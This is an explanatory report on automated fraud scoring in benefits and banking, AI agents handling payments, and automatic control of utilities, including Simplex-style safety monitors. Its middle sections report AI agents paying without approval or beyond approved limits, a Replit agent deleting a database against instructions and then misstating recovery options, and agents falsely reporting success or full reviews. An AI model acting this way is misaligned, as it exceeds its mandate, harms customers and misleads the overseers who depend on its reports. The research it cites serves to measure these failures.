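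The system probably flagged too many applications because over half of its training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applications. If half of the training cases and 7% of real applications were worth investigating, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of roughly 9%. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low, and a higher one would have been easy to set.

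The reversed bias is harder to explain. Drift is possible, since the test applications were more than a year old, and chance may have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants. A 22% gap would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. A pilot of this size can detect a gross failure, but it provides only weak evidence that a model is fair.

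Project manager Paul de Koning wanted another 12 months of testing. But the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked the city to stop in March 2022, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

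### Choosing which British claims to check

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a risk score since 2021 on requests for advances, which are repayable sums that people can receive before their first Universal Credit payment. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. The model sends high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or refuses them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) explains that these employees do not see the score or learn that a model selected the case, and that they also receive some low-risk requests chosen at random. This is a sensible defence against automation bias, and the random cases also provide labels for people the model would not have flagged.

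DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random sample. That figure alone doesn't show how many flagged claimants are honest or how much fraud the model misses. If 2% of all advances were fraudulent, about 6% of the flagged ones would be, and the other 94% would come from honest people. In a letter to MPs in December 2025, DWP estimated that the model had directly saved under £5 million in three years, from around 7,000 rejected requests. It estimated the fraud and error that remained in advances at between zero and £60 million a year. If the true figure was £30 million, the model was stopping about 5% of the total. DWP credits its wider controls with preventing much more, but it admitted in the same letter that it has no formal random programme to measure advance fraud precisely. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work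 and Pensions* (2026) summarises the letter.

A wrong flag also seems to do only modest harm in most cases. Half of the claimants whom the model flagged but staff then approved got their money within a day of asking, while those whom no fraud control flagged typically got it the same day. Before these controls, every applicant had to attend an interview in person.

The fairness analysis for 2024–25 compares how often the model referred people in different groups and how often staff then refused them the advance. DWP counts a refusal as a correct referral. A figure of 2 means the outcome was twice as likely for that group as for the comparison group.

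| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

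The results for older claimants are poor, and DWP promised to retrain the model. The oldest group made up only 0.1% of the data and consisted of people who had a younger partner or were moving from the older tax credits. Drift may explain this group's result, because a model trained on earlier claims would have had few examples of such people.

DWP judged the result for couples "good" because both numbers are below one. That standard is too lenient, because couples were referred almost as often as single people but their referrals were correct only a quarter as often. For example, if 40% of referrals of single claimants were correct, fewer than 10% of referrals of couples were.

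Whether the model treated non-UK nationals fairly depends on the definition of fairness. Their referrals were about as likely to be correct as those of UK nationals, so the model treated the groups equally by that measure. It failed by Amsterdam's measure, because non-UK nationals were at least 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to face a needless check. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, took no further action after DWP assured it that nationality was not a risk factor in the model, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). Amsterdam's experience shows why such an assurance is weak evidence that a model is fair.

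DWP could not test the model for discrimination by race, sex or disability, because too few of the people it flagged had answered the optional equality questions. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". DWP could put the equality questions directly to a random sample of claimants, though people under suspicion have good reason not to answer.

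A much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, checks claims already in payment. Until recently DWP selected these claims by automation and data matching (comparing them with other records) and expected about 30% to be incorrect, according to CPAG's *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*. After more than a million reviews, DWP announced that it had stopped over £1 billion in incorrect payments. If 30% were incorrect, about 700,000 of every million claims reviewed would have been correct.

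In November 2026 it emerged that DWP was testing an AI model to choose claims for these reviews. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP said staff would make all decisions, and that researchers warned the model could disadvantage some claimants. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), an MP had asked the month before how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of these referrals were correct, and how the results differed between groups. DWP replied that it did not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no figures. This answer can be accurate and still omit a model that selects people for review, because a review is not formally a fraud investigation.

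For a claimant, a fraud flag may differ little from a final decision. Stevens writes in *Risky business* that some claimants lost their benefit for months under an earlier DWP scheme after staff flagged them as a high fraud risk, and that one MP heard from 29 constituents whose payments had stopped. Even when an officer makes the final decision on a claim, most of the harm comes earlier if payment stops during the investigation.

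### Frozen and closed bank accounts

Banks monitor accounts for fraud and for money laundering. Fraud monitoring scores a payment in the seconds before it leaves, mostly to protect the customer from thieves. Money-laundering monitoring looks for patterns over weeks that suggest the customer is laundering money, such as many small cash deposits followed by a transfer abroad. Both usually combine fixed rules with scores.

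A bank that suspects fraud against a customer can call the customer to check. Since October 2024, British law has let payment firms with reasonable grounds for suspicion hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days while they do this. The firm must normally tell the customer that the payment is delayed and why.

Banks handle suspected money laundering differently. An analyst reviews the alert and may pass it to the bank's reporting officer, who must report any suspicion of crime to the National Crime Agency. To go ahead with a suspect payment, the bank asks the agency for consent and waits up to seven working days. If the agency refuses, the bank must hold the money for another 31 days, and a court can extend this by months. English courts have set a low bar for suspicion, a possibility that is more than fanciful, so an alert could meet it even if only 18% of such alerts are correct.

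The customer may hear nothing, because bank staff commit an offence, known as tipping off, if they reveal that the customer has been reported and this is likely to harm an investigation. The offence does not apply when there is no report, but banks still have reason to say little. If they explained every innocent delay, a launderer could infer from their silence that he had been reported. The secrecy also makes errors last longer. A customer could often explain an odd deposit in one telephone call, as many South African grant applicants could have done, but only if someone asks about it.

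Closing the account is often the cheapest option for the bank. A bank that considers only its own costs will set C in the threshold formula at little more than the lost profit on one customer, while L includes a possible fine. It will therefore close accounts at a probability of wrongdoing that would be far too low if C included the customer's missed wages and rent.

British banks reported closing about 45,000 accounts over financial crime concerns in 2016–17 and more than 343,000 in 2021–22, according to figures released by the FCA, the financial regulator. When the FCA surveyed 34 firms in 2023, the most common reasons they gave for closing accounts were inactivity and financial crime. Neither the figures nor the survey established how many of the customers were innocent or how many closures began with a model's alert. The Financial Ombudsman Service's figures can't provide an error rate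 either, because it looks at individual complaints. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, payment firms must usually give 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing an account. The rules make exceptions for suspected serious crime, where wrong flags are most likely to cause trouble.

### What the models are worth

The case for risk scores is strong in payments, where staff could not review every card payment in the seconds available. The trade body UK Finance reported that British banks prevented £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, while £722 million got through. The £1.45 billion figure comes from the industry itself and does not subtract the cost of blocking legitimate payments, but even a large deduction would leave a substantial benefit.

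The evidence from benefits is weaker. Universal Credit overpayments fell from a peak of 14.7% in 2021–22 to 8.5% in 2025–26, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of a DWP letter from May 2026. But DWP also hired staff and reviewed claims on a large scale in those years. The small direct savings from the advances model suggest that scoring contributed little to the fall.

A better argument for scoring claims with a model is that people are biased too. When Amsterdam tested its caseworkers, it found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Few agencies measure this before they bring in a model. Amsterdam ended its pilot and went back to those caseworkers, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the Pulitzer Center reporters that returning to the old process was also a decision.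 He is right, but a model's errors, like those of a fixed rule, can affect more people than any one caseworker's.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city against Smart Check, suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Many of its flags would also be wrong, because the same base-rate arithmetic applies, but the only consequence of each mistake would be an unnecessary letter.

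## AI agents that act inside bank accounts and official records

An AI agent, unlike a risk score, carries out a whole task, and its early actions change the account or record it works on later. It also takes instructions in ordinary language, so the person giving them can easily leave something out.

### Paying the household bills

The language model in an agent only produces text. A surrounding program gives it the customer's request and a list of tools, such as tools for reading a balance or sending a payment. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model writes a final report. In larger systems, a master agent assigns parts of the task to other agents (Quick, Colter and colleagues, *The Next Wave Arrives*, 2025).

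Suppose a customer has £1,400 in her account and writes, "Pay this month's bills, but leave me £300 for food." She owes £820 in rent, £95 for electricity, £40 for water and £380 on a credit card with a minimum payment of £25.

| Step | What the agent does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret | Decides which debts count as bills | It pays the card in full when she meant the minimum |
| Read | Looks up the balance and the amounts due | The water company took its £40 this morning, but the account does not show it yet |
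| Plan | Lists the payments and their dates | It forgets the £300 for food |
| Act | Sends each payment through the bank's software | The bank's reply gets lost, and the agent sends the rent again |
| Check | Looks for the payments in the account | It mistakes last month's electricity payment for this month's |
| Report | Tells her what it has done | It reports that everything is paid, although the bank rejected one payment |

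Paying the card in full would leave her £65, which breaks her instruction. She could pay anything from £25 to £145 and still have at least £300 left, but she didn't specify how much, so a relative doing this for her would probably ask.

### Fifty tasks in two simulated banks

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four leading models as agents on harder work of this kind. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7 each attempted 50 banking tasks eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts. In half of the tasks, the agent worked from a single assignment. In the other half, a simulated employee supplied information, approved actions and sometimes changed the instructions. Software checked the resulting transactions and records, and a language model graded the remaining requirements.

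The agents met every requirement in 41% of attempts. Individual models scored between 34% and 55% on the single assignments, and between 36.5% and 44% on the others. An agent could move all the money correctly and still fail because it had overwritten a colleague's note. The tasks were more complicated than most household payments, so these rates don't apply directly to ordinary bills.

In the single assignments, agents reached an acceptable main decision in 574 attempts but did not complete the required actions in 173 of them (30%). In one task, the bank had to credit a customer for two returned purchases and charge US$344.20 in fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, the agent deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again.

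Another task was to divide US$40,000 in cash among three business partners. The agents paid out exactly US$40,000 every time, but in 15 of 32 attempts they split it wrongly, and one partner received US$165 too much. Comparing only the totals would not have revealed the error.

A third task closely resembles the credit card problem. A business customer had US$10,105.91 left after the sale of a truck. He wanted to keep some of it for wages and use the rest to pay down a loan, but he did not say how much to keep. In one attempt, Grok asked, was told US$6,000 and divided the money accordingly. In another, Grok noted that nobody had given an amount, but it put all the money in the customer's everyday account without asking and offered to change this later. Simpler systems often cannot detect such a gap in their instructions.

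### Going beyond the mandate

An agent's mandate is what it has permission to do, for whom and up to what limit. Rupawalla examined nine tasks in which agents needed approval for a specific payment. The agents paid in 255 attempts, and in 41 of these the payment did not match an approval. The agent had no approval at all in 31 cases, paid too much in five and paid too little in five. One agent transferred US$51,800 when it had permission for US$43,650. Grok made no such errors in 67 attempts, while Gemini made 17 in 64.

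*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests agents on a wider range of work, using 286 tasks based on real cases in which agents had exceeded their authority. The agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, with no attacker involved. Text that agents read can also mislead them, but malicious text led to fewer violations in this experiment (17.6%).

*DelegationBench* (2026) reports that agents that asked the user first overstepped less often, but that models ask for permission less often when acting than they judge they should. Asking a model about its rules is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow them, since it may correctly answer that a payment needs approval and then send the same payment unapproved during a task.

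In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database of company records even though the user had told it to make no changes. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

### Paying twice

When an agent sends a rent payment and receives no reply, it cannot tell whether the bank got the request. Trying again may pay the rent twice, but giving up may leave it unpaid. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, simulated such faults in 25,930 runs with nine models. The agents issued charges, sent emails, opened support tickets and did similar work, while a ledger recorded every action that took effect.

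If the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, six leading models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before trying again. If the original request was still on its way, they found nothing when they checked, and they repeated the action in 56% of runs. In the household example, the agent would look for the £820 rent payment, find none and send another. Both payments would then arrive.

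After a lost reply, agents that checked the list of past actions before retrying still repeated 13.4% of actions when the list was out of date, compared with 0.8% when it was current. With no list, the leading models usually asked a human operator, and they repeated fewer actions than when they had one to check. An out-of-date list can therefore be worse than none, because the agent may rely on it instead of asking.

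Some services solve this problem with a unique reference, called an idempotency key, which the agent sends with each request. The service carries out the request only once, even if it arrives several times with the same reference. Li's billing service accepted these references, and the leading models repeated only 1.5% of actions on services that accepted them. The 56% figure therefore mostly reflects emails, tickets and other actions without this protection. But an agent that fills in a bank's web form, as a customer would, may have no way to send a reference.

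### Reporting success falsely

Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had repeated an action. A customer whose agent paid her rent twice would then learn about the second payment from her balance, perhaps when another payment failed.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 customer-service tasks that models from early 2026 or earlier had failed. The agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. One told a customer that it had processed a US$686 refund, but the database had no record of it. The share was only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The tasks also differed in other ways, so Advani does not attribute the whole gap to this check.

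Agents can also misreport how much they have read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a report that claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. An official who relied on such a report could refuse a claim for lack of a document that was in one of the unread files.

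Users report the same problem outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' descriptions of agent failures. In 679 of them (10.3%), the agent misstated what it had done. People who post about failures are not a random sample of users, so this figure does not measure how often agents misstate their actions.

### How small errors add up

An agent paying ten bills might take 40 steps if it has to read each bill, check the balance, send the payment and confirm it. Suppose it gets each step right 99.5% of the time, errors are independent, and it never corrects a mistake. The chance that all 40 steps succeed is then 0.995^40, or about 82%, so nearly one customer in five would have at least one error.

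*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability that n steps all succeed as pⁿ, where p is the probability that each step succeeds.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

An agent would need to be about 99.975% reliable at each step, or make one error in 4,000 steps, to complete 40 steps without error 99% of the time. Small improvements in reliability per step therefore greatly increase the chance of completing a long task without error.

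Errors are rarely independent. If 1,000 customers each need 40 steps, an error rate of 0.5% produces about 200 wrong steps. Independent errors would affect about 180 customers, most of them once. But if the agent misread the date format of one small bank, all 200 errors could fall on just five customers, who would have every step go wrong. At the other extreme, 200 customers could have one error each. The share of customers with no errors can therefore be anywhere from 80% to 99.5% with the same average reliability. Independent errors affect close to the largest possible number of customers.

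Average reliability can also change with task length. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, although models that reason before they answer largely avoided this. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open models the same first steps in shorter and longer tasks. Both were less accurate on those steps when the task was twice as long. If a longer task lowered reliability from 99.5% to 99% per step, the chance of completing 40 steps without error would fall from 82% to 67%.

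Researchers still disagree about how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Under that rule, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. In 2026, Ord concluded that the risk probably declines as the task goes on. Zhao shows that success rates for tasks of different lengths cannot settle the question, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can make the risk appear to fall even if it is constant or rising within each task.

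Running an agent twice and comparing the results also catches fewer errors than it would if the runs were independent, because both runs can misread an instruction in the same way and agree on the wrong payment. Zhao cites an analysis of tests by the research group METR, in which repeated runs of the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs.

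An agent is more likely to finish a task if it can correct its own errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered from 54.8% of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of 201 errors in web tasks. If the bill-paying agent corrected its errors as often, its chance of completing all 40 steps correctly would rise from 82% to about 91% at the desktop rate or 87% at the web rate. These estimates are probably too high for payments. An agent can retype a wrong amount before sending it, but afterwards it may need the recipient to return the money. It may also misread an instruction without noticing, and then it has no reason to correct the error.

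### Customers' own agents in American bank accounts

Quick and colleagues report that in 2025 OpenAI trained its ChatGPT Agent to refuse bank transfers and required the user's approval for purchases. By October 2026, customers were giving other agents their bank passwords. In *Scoop*, published on the news site Axios on 22 October, Mills (2026) reported that large American banks were detecting outside agents in customer accounts. She named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk.

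The report called these agents "unauthorized", but in most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a login. The bank had not agreed to this access, since most banks require people to log in themselves. Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), that many cases would simply involve customers sharing a password with an agent the bank had not vetted.

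The more serious allegation, from unnamed people familiar with the matter, is that some agents appeared to act beyond their customers' instructions. The same people said that agents had contacted bank call centres, but a call alone does not show that an agent exceeded its instructions, because the customer may have asked it to call. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

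A bank cannot easily tell these situations apart. It sees a valid password and a £380 card payment, but not the conversation in which the customer told her agent to pay the minimum. Banks also built their fraud defences for human users, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Mills reported that many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's activity.

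Mills gave no figures for the accounts involved, the actions beyond instructions or the money lost, so it is unknown whether customers lost any money. EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026) adds that Axios did not say which of the named banks knew of unauthorised access, and that Reuters had not independently confirmed the report. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that several big banks had already decided to let outside agents view accounts but not move money on their own.

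### Agents that banks and governments run themselves

A bank that runs its own agent can see both the instruction and the result and decide which tools the agent may use. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) describes agents doing back-office work at the American bank BNY and the Singaporean bank DBS. For example, a fund manager in Hong Kong might email BNY overnight New York time about a transfer that has not settled. An agent can read the message and collect the relevant records without waiting for the office to open. This is a sensible early use because staff can correct mistakes in the collected records before any money moves.

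Banks can also misjudge how much work their software will take over. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had linked to a new voice bot for customer calls, and admitted it still needed the staff. The bot did not control accounts, but the mistake resembles the one New Zealand's benefits ministry made with its review forms.

Ukraine's government introduced an agent called Diia.AI on its public services portal in September 2025. Its first service was an income certificate, which citizens request in a chat and receive in their online account. Issuing a certificate from existing records is less risky than changing the records, because the agency can replace a faulty certificate. But someone can still lose a loan or a benefit if nobody notices the error in time.

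## Automatic control of water, traffic and power

A control error that spills sewage cannot be undone, unlike a mistaken payment, which a bank can sometimes recover. Software that runs pumps, traffic signals and power lines also acts too often for staff to approve each action.

### The control loop

A control loop is a repeating cycle in which a controller measures a system and adjusts it. For example, when a pump fills a town's water tank, a sensor measures the water level, and the controller uses the reading to estimate the tank's current state, including how fast the water is rising. The controller then chooses an action, such as slowing the pump. Less water flows in, and the next reading shows the effect.

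A conventional controller follows a rule that engineers wrote. Under the simplest rule for the tank, the controller starts the pump when the water level falls to 4 metres and stops it when the level reaches 6. More elaborate rules change the pump's speed in proportion to the level's distance from a target, but they still depend on a few numbers that an engineer can check.

A learned controller develops its rule from past data or from practice in a simulator. It can use electricity prices and weather forecasts, and so learn to fill a water tank at night when power is cheap. But the rule may consist of millions of numbers, and engineers cannot predict every response by reading them. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) add in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that neural networks often run on software that delivers outputs after widely varying delays. If the water is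 still rising, a late command can do as much harm as a wrong one.

### Systems in use

Some of the clearest measurements of automatic control come from traffic signals. In 2012, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested a system called Surtrac at nine junctions in Pittsburgh. It detects approaching vehicles, calculates a schedule of green lights and changes the signals without human approval. Journeys through the area took about 25% less time than under the city's existing timings, and waiting time fell by about 40%. Some of that gain may have come from replacing old timings, which a conventional update would also have done. Google's Green Light analyses driving data and only suggests new timings, which city engineers can accept or reject. Google's own figure for the best results is a 30% reduction in stops.

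In South Bend, Indiana, software directly opens and closes sewer valves during storms to use spare room in the pipes, using flow measurements from more than 100 sensors. The volume of sewage that overflowed into the river fell by about 70% in the years after the city installed the system. The city also carried out other sewer works in that period, so the software may not account for the whole drop.

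Automatic switches on the power lines of Chattanooga, Tennessee, also work on their own to detect a damaged section, cut it off and reroute electricity around it. During a storm in July 2012, they reduced the number of customers with long outages from about 80,000 to under 40,000. The Danish network company N1 uses AI only for advice. According to Economy for Everyone's *Physical World Control* (2026), its software analyses more than 180,000 cable cabinets to identify unnecessary inspections, saving thousands of technician hours, while technicians remain responsible for inspection and repair. That figure is third-hand and appears to come partly from the software's supplier.

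Surtrac calculates its schedules, and Chattanooga's switches follow fixed logic, so neither is evidence for learned control. The best-known example comes from Google's private data centres. In 2018 the company let a learned system adjust the cooling directly and reported energy savings of about 30%. It placed separate safety limits on the system and kept a conventional controller ready to take over.

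Economy for Everyone found no named American case in which AI made a decision about the power grid that people could not practically override and that demonstrably harmed consumers. This is mildly reassuring, but few learned systems seem to have such control, and utilities rarely publish near misses.

### Unfamiliar conditions, incomplete goals and lost practice

Learned controllers are least reliable in conditions that their training did not cover. Nesti and colleagues describe such conditions as a common cause of bad outputs from neural networks. Suppose a water main bursts and the tank starts to empty quickly. A controller trained only on ordinary days may treat the flow as high demand and pump harder, sending more water into the street. The extra pumping then changes the next reading, which may be even less like the training data. An operator who saw the tank emptying at 3 a.m. might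 doubt that demand was the cause, since people use little water at that hour.

A controller can also do what its designers rewarded and still cause harm. If they reward it only for cutting energy costs, it may keep a water tank nearly empty until electricity gets cheaper, leaving too little water for a fire. It may also let water stand in the tank so long that the chlorine breaks down. The designers could also reward it for avoiding both problems, but a large enough saving might still outweigh that reward. A fixed minimum water level is safer because the controller cannot go below it to save money.

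When automation works well for months, operators get less practice at running the plant by hand. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the American cybersecurity agency with eight partner agencies, warns that staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. Researchers have also studied this effect in experiments. It makes a manual fallback, the simpler procedure staff use when the system cannot be trusted, less reliable than plans suggest. An operator who last ran the pumps by hand two years ago will probably next have to do so during a storm or a power cut.

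### The Simplex arrangement

Engineers can limit the damage from a bad controller without understanding how it works. In the Simplex arrangement, a complex controller runs the equipment, and a simple monitor can switch control to a proven backup.

In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described their architecture as a way for factories to install new control software without risking a shutdown. To demonstrate it, they used a computer to balance a pendulum upright and invited the audience to put bugs in the control program. A backup controller kept the bugs from making the control worse.

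Applied to the water tank, the arrangement works as follows:

1. The complex controller selects a pump speed to keep costs low.
2. The monitor reads the water level and checks whether the backup could still prevent an overflow if it took over at the next check.
3. If it could, the complex controller stays in charge.
4. If it could not, the monitor disconnects the complex controller, and the backup shuts off the inflow.
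5. Once the level has fallen well below the danger zone, the monitor or an operator reconnects the complex controller.

Step 2 looks ahead because a tank can be below its limit but already certain to overflow. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) compare this to a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time to avoid a crash.

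Suppose the water must stay below 8 metres and can rise by 0.5 metres a minute. The monitor checks the level once a minute, and the inflow takes two minutes to shut off. In the worst case, the level is just under the switching point at one check, so the monitor does nothing. The water rises for a minute before the next check and for two more while the inflow shuts off. That makes three minutes, or 1.5 metres:

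Switching level = 8 − 0.5 × (1 + 2) = 6.5 metres

The monitor must switch at any reading of 6.5 metres or more. If it switched only at 7 metres, the water could reach almost 8.5 metres.

Only the monitor and the backup need this kind of proof. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to repeat it when they change the complex controller. The two controllers also do not have to do the same job equally well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between a controller's abilities and its authority to act, which lasts only while the monitor's conditions hold. A runtime check, a separate test of each proposed action just before it takes effect, can limit payments in a similar way.

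The complex controller can be a person. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his jet dived from above 17,000 feet. An automatic system detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A monitor can also switch too early. If it took over at 5 metres, it would keep interrupting the learned controller and lose much of the savings, and staff might then disable it. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. If the monitor returned control at 6.4 metres, it and the learned controller could keep swapping control and wear out the valves, so the return level should be much lower, perhaps 5 metres.

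The hardest part may be finding a safe backup controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) notes that a provably safe backup can be difficult to create, and proposes a design that checks the backup's plans during operation instead. Even for the water tank, no single action is safe forever. Shutting off the inflow prevents an overflow, but the town eventually runs out of water. Power networks are harder still, because supply must match demand every second and switching off a power station can cause a blackout.

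Traffic signals have an easier fallback. Many have a separate conflict monitor that switches the lights to flashing if two crossing roads get a green at once. The monitor guards against this most dangerous mistake, though poor timing software can still cause long queues.

### A bad sensor

The tank calculation assumes that the sensor reading is right. Sha and colleagues make the same assumption in general terms when they require that the controllers be able to observe the state of the equipment. In the table below, the inflow runs at full speed, and in one case the sensor sticks at 6.4 metres after the first minute.

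| Minute | True level, working sensor | True level, stuck sensor | Reading from stuck sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 m | 5.9 m | 5.9 m |
| 1 | 6.4 m | 6.4 m | 6.4 m |
| 2 | 6.9 m, backup starts to shut off the inflow | 6.9 m | 6.4 m |
| 3 | 7.4 m | 7.4 m | 6.4 m |
| 4 | 7.9 m, inflow stops | 7.9 m | 6.4 m |
| 5 | 7.9 m | 8.4 m, above the limit | 6.4 m |

The monitor applies its rule correctly every minute but never switches. A smaller error can also make it switch too late. If the sensor reads half a metre low, the monitor does not switch until the true level is at least 7 metres, and the water will reach or pass the limit before the inflow stops.

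A bad reading can also make the backup do the wrong thing. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a failed navigation system could make the F-16's rescue system roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. They recommend checking that data keeps arriving and that the values are plausible. In the tank, a test would raise an alarm if the level did not change for three minutes while the pump ran at full speed.

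A second sensor helps most if it works differently from the first. Two identical pressure gauges can clog with the same sediment, but a float that trips a switch at 6.5 metres would probably still work. Identical copies of software can also fail together. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that copying a system does not protect against faults in its design, and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. According to *GURU* (2026), the main concern about safeguards failing together in nuclear plants is software faults shared by all identical copies.

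A separate backup sensor helps only if it is in the right place. In December 2005, pumps overfilled the upper reservoir of the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri because its level gauges had come loose and read too low. Backup probes should have stopped the pumps, but they sat higher than the lowest part of the wall, so water poured over the wall before reaching them. The wall gave way and released more than a billion gallons of water, which swept away a family of five, who all survived. The plant used conventional automation, but a learned controller reading the same gauges would have faced the same problem.

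### What the cyber agencies advise

CISA and its partners, from seven countries in all, published guidance on 3 December 2025 on using AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment such as dams, waterworks and traffic signals. Its four principles are to understand AI, assess whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

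The practical advice is for owners to first ask whether an established technology would meet their needs. If they do use AI, they should test it away from the live plant and watch for drift as equipment or conditions change. They should send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access back into the control network. Staff should practise checking its outputs against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or their own senses. For example, an operator might hear a pump straining when the model has no data about it.

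CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and returning to conventional automation or manual operation when performance falls below a set threshold. Large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information. The guidance says plant operations typically use predictive models and business systems typically use language models, so for most owners, following this advice mostly means keeping that separation.

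Requiring a human in the loop is harder when a system acts every few seconds. The guidance warns that problems can escalate before operators notice, and suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. This is close to Simplex, with a person as part of the backup. The guidance gives no figures for the thresholds. A waterworks and a traffic department need different ones, but a utility could follow the advice and still set a threshold that is far too lax.

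### San Francisco's stalled robotaxis

A backup that depends on people can fail when many machines need help at once. Waymo's driverless taxis are a private service, but they share the streets with ambulances and buses. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic signals.

The cars' software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. However, the outage caused a spike in requests, and some cars stood in traffic while waiting for an answer.

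*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) has the best figures. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary from the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) both wrongly report these stoppages as more than 1,500 separate cars. In 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on without anyone coming to move it. The remaining 4% amounted to about 64 stoppages.

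A stalled Waymo car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency hotline, one of which lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo says emergency workers had to move two cars themselves, while SFMTA counts at least four such incidents.

Such a queue can form even when staff have plenty of spare capacity on a normal day, because one event can affect all the cars at once. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer one request a minute, and the cars together normally send five a minute. If a power cut raises that to 30, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 20 minutes for an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which can cut cars off from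 remote help.

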